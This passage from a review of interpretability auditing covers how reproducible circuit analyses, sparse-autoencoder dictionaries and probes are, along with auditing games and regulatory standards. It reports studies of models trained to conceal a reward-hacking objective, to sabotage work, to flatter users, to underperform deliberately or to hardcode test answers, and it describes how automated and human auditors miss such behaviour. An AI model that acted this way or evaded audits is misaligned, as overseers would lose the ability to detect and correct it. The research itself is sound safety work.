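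Among circuits of equal size, only 27.5 per cent of pairs disagree. Leaving size out of the statement as well barely changes the figure (27.1 per cent). Among random circuits of matching size, 42 per cent of pairs disagree.

But the 27.5 per cent average includes the largest circuits, which never disagree. Mahale's results for each size imply that about 45 per cent of same-size pairs disagree among circuits with at most 2,000 edges. These smaller circuits are the most worth recording, because a circuit with 10,000 edges keeps almost a third of the model's edges and explains little.

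### What the 73 per cent depends on

The flip rate leaves out more than half of the specifications because they gave no statement. But an analyst who had nothing to report would disagree with one who reported a finding. If "no finding" counts as a tenth outcome, the flip rate is 67 per cent. In half of all pairs, only one analyst has a finding, and these pairs account for most of the flips. Both analysts would report the same statement in only 6 per cent of pairs.

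The missing specifications also distort the mix of settings. Comprehensiveness, one of the four performance measures, tests how much the model's behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed. Of the 3,960 specifications that used it, 13 were rejected. Sufficiency tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, and 78 per cent of the specifications that used it were rejected. As a result, 52 per cent of the statements come from comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25 per cent.

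Many of the surviving circuits are also poor explanations. The smallest gave the right answer on about 51 per cent of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would have rejected them, and disagreement between circuits that do not perform the task is weak evidence of how much good circuits disagree.

This also weakens Mahale's reply to an objection. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few edges in common can carry out the same mechanism, so different circuits need not mean different explanations. Mahale replies by comparing which prompts each circuit gets right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right on 70 per cent of prompts would agree on 58 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with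 1 being perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

If the small circuits are guessing, we would expect a low kappa between them. The large circuits are right about 95 per cent of the time, so a low kappa between them means only that their few errors fall on different prompts. They could still share the mechanism that produces the correct answers. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts, as Makou and colleagues did, would be more informative.

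The study also gives every specification equal weight. Real analysts copy one another's code and default settings, so two of them would probably agree more often than two specifications picked at random from the grid. But the grid includes only the options in one library, and analysts using other tools could disagree in further ways. The 73 per cent figure therefore applies only to this grid.

Mahale tried changing the rule's boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed, and the flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 per cent, so the choice of boundaries isn't responsible for the result. A more serious question is whether layer bands belong in a filing at all. The statements describe where in the model a behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Every specification studies the same behaviour, so all the analysts would agree that GPT-2 completes the sentence with the name that appeared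 once. They would disagree about location, which may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a system discriminates or deceives.

Finally, this study has one author and covers one old model and one task. But Mahale publicly committed to the analysis plan and decision thresholds before running the main experiment, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes, so it is unlikely that the result was picked after the fact. A smaller replication on Pythia 160M has a public plan but no results yet.

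### A planted objective and four teams

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden problem and ask auditors to find it. The auditors draw conclusions about what the model does, and the researchers can check these against the known answer. In the best-known example, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the trainers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

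*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is a much better result than Mahale's, but with so few teams it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. When the teams are compared in pairs, as Mahale compared specifications, three of the six pairs agreed on the objective and three did not.

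More games with people would be hard to arrange because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a statistically useful sample. Anthropic researchers therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

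The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate how well the agent would do on a new problem, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

If a single run finds the objective 13 per cent of the time, two independent runs would both find it less than 2 per cent of the time and both miss it 76 per cent of the time. Two auditors can therefore agree quite often because neither has found anything. A flip rate alone would not distinguish this from agreement on the right answer.

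### Sixteen runs on the same model

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent named ten possible behaviours, and a language model judged whether any matched the planted one.

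With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, but the rate varied widely between behaviours. For the animal-welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, it succeeded in 60 of 64 runs across four models. For deference to users who are wrong, it succeeded in 17 of 64.

When the agent could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many test conversations, it found the deference in 41 runs instead of 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 instead of 60. Agents with the transcripts relied on them too heavily and asked the model fewer questions of their own.

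One model was trained to be sceptical of specific laws on AI, and its results show how much the verdict can depend on the tool and on luck. The last column below treats the 16 runs as 16 auditors and gives the share of the 120 possible pairs in which one found the behaviour and the other did not:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 12.5% |
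| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 53% |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 23% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 15 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 15 of 16 | 12.5% |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with given words. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In both cases, a second model wrote a variety of prompts for the agent.

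Every run used the same public SAE, so differences in seed or dictionary size did not affect the 53 per cent figure. All of the disagreement came from how the agent used the SAE. Two real auditors who had each trained their own SAE would have had both sources of variation.

The first and last rows have the same rate of disagreement, but nearly all the runs miss the behaviour with chat alone, while nearly all find it with text completion.

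Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case because the tools helped in it. Across all 56 models, SAEs made little difference, and the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Text completion with a helper model did best, at 58 per cent. But in a game run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, tools without that access were not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

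### Different evidence, same conclusion

In the AI-regulation case, the SAE showed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent took this as a hint and questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed in its answers. Runs with the other tools reached the same conclusion from different starting points. Anthropic describes its own agent working similarly on a model that recommended bottled water too often. The agent got the idea from an interpretability tool and then checked it.

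This may be the main reason auditors can agree in these games even though dictionaries and circuits are unstable. An auditor needs the interpretability tool only for clues about where to look, and can then check those clues by questioning the model. It doesn't matter if another auditor's dictionary has different latents, as long as some clue leads to the same questions. Mahale's statements about early and late layers can't be checked this way, because nothing the model says or does in conversation could settle which layers are responsible.

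Auditors with the same evidence can also reach different conclusions. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not work out what the latent indicated.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a clearer case, although their audit used conversations and no interpretability tools. They ran an automated auditor on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, using the transcripts and reports. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur.

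The automated auditor's summary reports and average scores flagged only one of the three. It had the incriminating transcripts for the other two and had almost always described each one correctly. But it averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which contained minor misbehaviour, and this obscured the important ones. The person and the program disagreed about two of the five models because they summarised the same material differently. There was only one human auditor, so the experiment can't show whether a second would have agreed with him.

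Verdicts also become less repeatable as the rule to be described becomes more complicated. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests an agent with nine interpretability tools on models that follow a known decision rule. On a model with a one-step rule, the agent recovered the rule in all five runs, with only slight differences in wording. On a model that followed a decision tree combining a car's fuel economy, interior and horsepower, the agent reported a structurally different rule on almost every run and never recovered the whole tree. Its rules ranged in accuracy from 0.47 to 0.87. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this problem but does not remove it.

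### How often evaluators disagree about a finding

A regulator might instead ask a second expert to check the first analyst's work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two such checks agree. The study collected 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. A human expert and an automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, independently assessed each project with the same checklist, which covers, for example, whether the code runs, whether the results support the conclusions and whether a finding holds on a new model.

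The experts and MechEvalAgent gave the same answer on more than 80 per cent of checklist items, but their lists of faults agreed much less. The experts found 87 faults, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. Both found 49 per cent of the 138 distinct faults. The agreement rate on checklist items is higher because most items pass, and two evaluators who both overlook a fault count as agreeing.

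In one project, an AI agent calculated a key result from only the first 20 examples without saying so. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The human expert didn't notice the problem. In another project, the expert noticed that a supporting figure came from a single translation task rather than the whole experiment, but MechEvalAgent missed this.

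Some of the disagreement was about what the checklist meant, so a shared checklist is not enough if its terms are vague. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30 to 40 per cent of the time on whether code was redundant, because MechEvalAgent flagged repeated blocks of code and the experts did not. For one group of projects, they agreed 30 per cent of the time on whether a method would work on another task.

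When the automated evaluator didn't have the code, or wasn't allowed to run it, its agreement with the experts dropped to about 45 per cent on average, and it failed far more projects. Two auditors of the same system could easily differ in the same way if the provider gave them different levels of access.

Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which accounts for some of the extra faults. With a majority vote, agreement rose to 89 per cent. The three experts co-wrote the study, and only one of them reviewed each project, so there is no figure for how often two human experts disagree, which is the comparison a regulator would most want.

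### When nobody knows the answer

Agreement is easy to score when the behaviour is planted, because a judge can compare each report with the known answer. *AuditBench* also scored runs generously, counting a run as a success if any one of its ten guesses was right. An auditor who submitted ten guesses about a commercial system would not have given a verdict. Two runs could therefore both succeed while ranking different behaviours first.

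In other ways the scoring was too strict. The models already had quirks before anyone planted one, and an agent that reported one of those instead would have been marked wrong even though its report was true. In a real audit, two auditors might each report a different genuine problem. They could then agree on whether the model is safe to release while disagreeing about what is wrong with it.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves visible traces in a model's activations. In *AuditBench*, the training method alone had a large effect. With the same 14 behaviours, agents succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22 per cent on the hardest, across all tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help in these games would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

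Not knowing the right answer matters most when an audit finds nothing. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of finding a problem, as in Anthropic's game, there is about a 25 per cent chance that ten independent runs will all miss it, and it takes 22 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. An auditor can make this calculation only after measuring the success rate on a planted problem. When nobody knows what problems a model has, ten clean reports could mean that the model is safe or that all ten auditors missed the same thing.

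## Methods that make independent training runs agree

When auditors each train their own SAEs, some of their disagreement comes from the training, and better training might remove it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Other groups have changed the training to raise that agreement.

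### How much agreement is possible

Song and colleagues measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors under the best one-to-one matching. A score of 1 means the vectors are the same apart from order, length and sign. Ignoring sign can slightly overstate agreement, because most SAEs do not allow negative activations, so opposite decoder vectors make opposite contributions.

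Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million training tokens and three runs. They tried various settings for each SAE design and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is a best case for that set-up. A similar score seems possible without this search, since *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.81 for TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12, trained with a standard recipe. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries would probably have scored lower, because even the latents on which their two matchings agreed had an average cosine similarity of only 0.72.

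The 0.80 is the average cosine between paired latents, not the share of latents that have a match. It would also be 0.80 if three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35. Rare latents agreed least. Those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times per million. The score is therefore least reassuring for an auditor looking for a rare trigger.

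### Restricting the dictionary

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the directions they can learn. The archetypal SAE (Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this by tying its dictionary to the data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as grouping the activations into clusters, then building the decoder vectors from the cluster centres. Each decoder vector must be a weighted average of data points, so two runs with the same cluster centres can differ only within the region that the data cover.

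Song and colleagues warn that this restriction may make the dictionary less expressive. Suppose the direction $f_2$ for the word "short" never occurs without the direction $f_1$ for "starts with S", so that the only activations are $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. Every weighted average of these activations contains $f_1$ at full strength, so no latent can point along $f_2$ alone. Choi and colleagues tried to include archetypal SAEs in their comparison but could not find settings that gave stable results. They may have missed the right settings, but their difficulty is a concern for a method intended to be reproducible.

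In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) instead penalise large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They start each decoder vector as a copy of its encoder vector (tied initialisation). They also keep decoder vectors at length 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. When a latent improves reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, training shrinks those weights to zero.

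On Pythia 70M, the share of surviving latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent with the penalty, but about 90 per cent of all latents died. With 40 latents active per token, the unpenalised SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. The gain may therefore come largely from the smaller dictionary.

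They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Among latents with a valid description, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. Of the 300 penalised latents they sampled, 115 had no valid description, and counting those as failures would lower the 13.0 per cent to 8.

Separate tests on images of handwritten digits used tied initialisation and fixed-length decoder vectors, without any weight penalty. These two changes raised the share of latents with a similar decoder vector in another run from 4 to 48 per cent. Under the strict rule, which also compares encoders, the share rose only from 0 to 1.7 per cent, so checking the decoders alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

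Another approach puts the latents in order. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who train SAEs so that progressively longer initial stretches of the list of latents must each reconstruct the activation. These extra reconstruction targets might raise agreement between runs, though the order itself would not, since any pairing rule already ignores it. Two latents that span a plane can reconstruct it equally well at many angles, but if the first must also do as well as possible alone, one direction is best for it. This would help with the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

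A looser ordering is not enough to make runs agree. Matryoshka SAEs order their latents by level, but they had the lowest agreement of the seven designs that Choi and colleagues compared on CLIP, a model that links images and text. With 12,288 latents, their average cosine similarity between runs was 0.27, compared with 0.56 for TopK SAEs.

Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs together and encourages them to learn similar features. The method cannot help two auditors who work separately, and agreement between the SAEs is not independent evidence because they influenced each other during training.

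### Solving for each activation

Choi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the encoder, which computes all the latents' activations in a single step. Suppose a dictionary has the decoder vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, and the model's activation is $(1,0)$. If the encoder vectors are the same as the decoder vectors and there is no threshold, the latents fire at 1 and 0.8, and the reconstruction is $(1.64,0.48)$. The first latent alone would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the encoder computes the second latent's activation without subtracting what the first already explains. A trained encoder does better, but it still makes errors that affect how the dictionary changes during training.

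Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation $h$, it searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary:

$$z(h)=\arg\min_{z\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|h-W_{dec}z-b_{dec}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

It then adjusts the strengths of the chosen latents without the penalty, since the penalty makes those strengths too small. Finally, it updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty when latents that fire together point in nearly the same direction. Finding the code is a convex problem, but learning the dictionary is not, so the result still depends on the starting point.

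Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. Averaged over 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, ConSDL's matched decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the activations of its matched latents had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of the other designs. The best other design on each measure was only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent behind, so ConSDL mainly improves agreement on when latents fire.

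With 12,288 latents on Pythia, training took about ten times as long as for a TopK SAE, and using the finished dictionary took 22 times as long. At the measured speeds, training on 500 million tokens would take about 87 minutes instead of 9 on one H100 GPU, excluding the time to run the language model. That is practical here, but Choi and colleagues have not tested models with billions of parameters.

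ConSDL also seems to make the latents depend more on dictionary size. In CLIP, a latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six narrower ones in a larger dictionary, for details such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs learned almost the same retriever latent at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. The same tendency appeared in all four models. ConSDL should therefore help two auditors agree when they use different seeds, but it may make them agree less if they choose different dictionary sizes.

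### A condition under which runs must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* shows that two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still report different latents for the same input. Suppose both runs learn the decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and may use two latents at a time. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two vectors, but it is also about 0.714 times the sum of the last two. One run could therefore use the first two latents and the other run the last two.

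The paper then proves that two runs learn nearly the same dictionary and codes under certain conditions. Both runs must reconstruct almost every activation accurately. The latents active on any two inputs must point in clearly different directions, which rules out the example above. Latents must also occur in varied combinations, so that no latent always appears with the same companion. After a conference accepted the paper, the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that a further assumption about how freely the latents' strengths vary was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof.

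Language-model activations probably don't meet these conditions well. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but the errors on Pythia were between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations scaled to length 1. Some natural features also occur only alongside others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent that correctly detects initial S would fire whenever a latent for "short" does.

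The paper's changes to the TopK SAE had mixed results on Pythia 160M. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| Design | Reconstruction error | Average decoder cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Allow negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
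| Penalise overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Encode in several steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 latents active per token, an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of them. Allowing negative activations raises this to about 31, but slightly worsens reconstruction and lowers the score for removing misleading correlations. The other two changes follow the theory more closely, but each lowered agreement. The three changes together gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data that better fit the theory's assumptions. The theory therefore seems sound, but real activations or the difficulty of training on them prevent the full benefit.

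### Keeping the latents that recur

One method is to build a dictionary from latents that reappear in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled decoder vectors from several TopK runs on GPT-2, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappears. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible latents and trained it briefly. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and it was competitive on standard benchmarks. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did much worse.

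A modest number of source runs was enough, but even that multiplies the compute needed for training. The brief training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Selecting by recurrence also tends to discard latents that rarely fire, which an audit may need.

Keeping only the most influential latents can shrink a dictionary much further. Jedryszek and Crook cite a 2025 method by Martin-Linares and Ling that repeatedly retrains an SAE and carries forward the latents that contribute most to predicting the next token. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents persisted.

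### Certifying that a feature counts as recovered

*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) derives certificates that a finding from a single training run would survive another, for artificial data with known features. A feature counts as recovered if some latent is within a set angle of it. Suppose the limit is 30 degrees and a latent in the first run's dictionary is 20 degrees from the feature. The feature is then certain to be recovered in the second run if that run's dictionary has a latent within 10 degrees of the first latent, which means a cosine of at least 0.985.

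Independent training runs are rarely that similar. Tajfar and Tajfar trained three dictionaries of 1,024 latents on data built from 384 features, using different seeds. The certificates were never wrong, but they gave no non-trivial guarantee for any feature across seeds, or even between two stages of the same run. Overly cautious proofs only partly explain this, because 213 of the 384 features (55 per cent) counted as recovered under some seeds but not others. Yet the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent changed by at most 0.0054. A summary score can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable even when findings about individual features vary with the seed.

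This evidence warrants some caution. The two authors are independent researchers, and AI agents drafted most of the work, including the proofs, code and text. An AI reviewer checked the proofs, but no mathematician apart from the authors has. The recovery threshold was strict (a cosine above 0.86), and the study did not include a real language model.

### Linear probes

An auditor who knows what to look for may not need a dictionary. A linear probe learns one direction $w$ from activations $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, which are 1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. A common choice is to minimise

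$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot h_i}\right)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

For any positive $\lambda$, this function is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, so every run that reaches it gives the same probe, whatever the seed. Without the penalty, the function has no minimum if a probe can separate the examples perfectly, because the first term keeps falling as $w$ grows.

Supervision also reduces the effect of the seed when a probe uses SAE latents. Choi and colleagues picked the most informative latents for each of 113 classification tasks on Pythia. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For TopK SAEs, it averaged 0.72 with one latent and 0.80 with five, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across three seeds. The number of latents therefore affected the average far more than the seed did, although this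 average can hide variation between seeds on individual tasks. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes on SAE latents did not consistently outperform strong methods that use the activations directly.

The analyst still has to choose the labels, layer and training examples. If one auditor labeled every mention of a bomb as harmful and another labeled only requests to build one, their probes would detect different things. Results also depend on the probe's input. Smith and colleagues' 2025 probes for harmful intent did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks when trained on SAE reconstructions, and a probe for a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B needs a different token as its input in later layers.

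Auditors who train probes on the same examples can all get the same faulty probe. Suppose all the harmful prompts in a training set are long and all the harmless ones are short. If the model represents harm and length along two perpendicular directions with equal strength, the best probe gives both the same weight. A short harmful prompt then gets a positive contribution from harm and an equal negative one from length. These add up to zero, so the probe cannot classify the prompt.

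### Agreement without correctness

Independent SAE runs can share errors too, because they share an objective. For example, feature absorption lowers the loss in every run, so all of them may learn a general latent with the same gaps. The identifiability conditions do not rule this out, because they concern the latents a run has learned. Absorption even makes the combinations of active latents more varied, since the latent for "short" then fires without the one for "starts with S".

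Choosing a method by agreement alone can favour a worse dictionary. When Choi and colleagues removed both the adjustment of strengths and the penalty on similar latents from ConSDL, the average cosine similarity between runs on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.84. But about 9,300 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method.

Dictionaries can recover the true features well even when they agree less with each other. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77, because each run had spare latents that could differ from those in other runs.

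Agreement is still useful evidence. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial datasets, the correlation between agreement and recovery of the true dictionary was 0.90. But these data were sums of a few fixed directions, as the methods assume, and real activations may not have this structure. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone does not show that a method has found the truth.

Some researchers doubt that a unique dictionary is the right goal. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a definitive list. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* objects that two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms cannot both be correct. That claim is too broad, because different dictionaries can describe the same subspace or manifold equally well. The objection is more convincing when each auditor claims that particular latents are the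 model's own units.

Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful decomposition is worth more if it is stable, because researchers can reuse their labels instead of interpreting every new dictionary. They also accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run. How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on how an auditor uses the dictionary. An auditor who treats a latent only as a clue, then confirms the behaviour by testing the model, does not need uniqueness. An auditor who reports that a specific latent is the model's representation of deception, or that no such latent exists, needs other runs to give the same result and evidence that the runs do not all share the same error.

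## What a standard would have to fix for two auditors to agree

Better training can make independent dictionaries more alike, but two auditors must also agree on what to train, what to test and what counts as a finding. A written standard could settle these choices before an audit begins.

### What the rules ask for now

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify the protocols. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request), regulators presume that it meets the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice.

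In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and conditions. ISO 5725 uses a stricter definition, which requires different laboratories to agree. An auditor who retrained an SAE with the original code and seed could satisfy the chapter's definition even if every other seed gave a different dictionary. Varying the seed fits better under internal validity, for which the chapter suggests rerunning evaluations under different conditions.

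The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and models trained to have a known problem. They include no interpretability method, but the list is open-ended, and evaluation teams must get access to activations and gradients where appropriate. Signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and interpretability is one obvious way to help do that. Mahale's study started from the AI Act's separate duty to document high-risk systems, and a circuit is only one possible basis for that documentation.

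Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois is the third US state to place such obligations on large AI developers and the only one of the three to require outside audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance" (statute, quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

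A compliance audit may not require examining the model. If a developer had promised to carry out an interpretability analysis, the auditor could confirm that it took place without training any dictionaries.

Neither Article 55 nor the Commission's chapter specifies how an auditor should train a dictionary or trace a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving and proposes a framework for evaluating interpretability claims.

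### How measurement standards establish agreement

Under ISO 5725, the evidence that a method gives consistent results comes from an interlaboratory trial. The organisers send identical samples to several laboratories, and each laboratory measures them several times by the same written method. The analysis treats each result as a sum of three parts:

$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $B$ is the laboratory's own offset, which stays the same whenever it repeats the measurement, and $e$ is the random error of a single measurement. The variance of $e$ is the repeatability variance $\sigma_r^2$, and the variance of $B$ is the between-laboratory variance $\sigma_L^2$. Because the two parts are independent, the reproducibility variance is their sum:

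$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

Suppose four laboratories each train five SAEs on the same model and report what share of a fixed list of directions each dictionary contains. Their averages are 60, 70, 70 and 80 per cent, and results within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points. The repeatability variance is then 4. The variance of the four averages is 66.7, and subtracting the 0.8 (4 divided by 5) expected from within-laboratory variation leaves a between-laboratory variance of about 65.9. Adding the repeatability variance gives a reproducibility variance of 69.9, or a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

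Two results should differ by less than about 2.8 standard deviations 95 per cent of the time. That is 5.6 points for two results from the same laboratory and 23 points for results from different laboratories. A laboratory that only changed its own seed would greatly overestimate how well others would agree with it. Nearly all the variance comes from something the laboratories did differently, such as their choice of dictionary size, so the written method would have to fix that choice. Asking each laboratory for more seeds would hardly help.

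ISO 5725 also distinguishes precision, which is how close results are to one another, from trueness, which is how close their average is to an accepted reference value. A trial can measure precision on any model, but measuring trueness requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer to a question such as whether a commercial model represents deception.

### Two auditors and one direction

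An audit usually ends in a verdict rather than a percentage. Suppose a standard supplies a reference direction, such as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, and asks whether a dictionary contains a match for it. Two auditors each train one dictionary with their own seed. If the direction has a reappearance probability of $p$, both auditors answer yes with probability $p^2$ and both answer no with probability $(1-p)^2$. The probability that they agree is

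$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At $p = 0.75$, the average for latents in the 96 training runs on GPT-2, the probability that two auditors agree is $0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625$. Agreement would be higher for a latent chosen at random from that dictionary, because many latents reappear almost always or almost never. If the stable latents reappear with probability 0.98, the unstable ones with probability 0.02 and the rest with probability 0.62, two auditors agree on about 80 per cent of latents.

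The ISO variances also apply to these yes-or-no verdicts. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and $p$ is the probability of a yes, then the variance of a single answer is $p(1-p)$. The auditors disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice that variance.

Each auditor could instead train 11 dictionaries and report the majority answer. At $p = 0.75$, at least six of the 11 contain a match with probability 0.966, and agreement between the auditors rises to about 0.93. At $p = 0.5$, however, the majority is still a coin toss, and agreement stays at 0.5 however many runs each auditor adds. In that case, neither yes nor no is a good description of the result, so the standard needs a third verdict, "inconclusive". For example, it could require a match in at least nine of 11 runs for a yes and in at most two for a no:

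| $p$ | One run each: agree | Majority of 11: agree | Three verdicts: agree | Three verdicts: one yes, one no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 63% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 93% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | nearly 100% | 97% | nearly 0% |

Allowing an inconclusive verdict changes which directions auditors disagree about, but doesn't eliminate disagreement. A direction with $p = 0.75$ is close to the new boundary between yes and inconclusive, so the auditors agree less often than they would under a majority rule. But when they disagree, it is almost always because one says yes and the other says the evidence is insufficient, not because one says yes and the other says no.

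None of this helps if the auditors use different settings. If the direction appears in 90 per cent of dictionaries trained with one auditor's settings and 10 per cent of those trained with the other's, the auditors agree 18 per cent of the time with one run each. With 11 runs each and a majority rule, they agree less than 0.1 per cent of the time, because each auditor more reliably reaches the answer their own settings favour, and those answers differ. The refusal direction in Qwen may be such a case, where the setting that differs is the training text.

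### Prescribing the seed, code and settings

The simplest way to get agreement is to have both auditors run the same program with the same seed. They should then get nearly the same dictionary, whatever the value of $p$. The standard might also have to name the hardware, because different chips can round numbers differently and a long training run can amplify the differences. This approach works best as a check on honesty and competence, since a second auditor who reruns the code will notice if the first made up a figure or used the wrong file.

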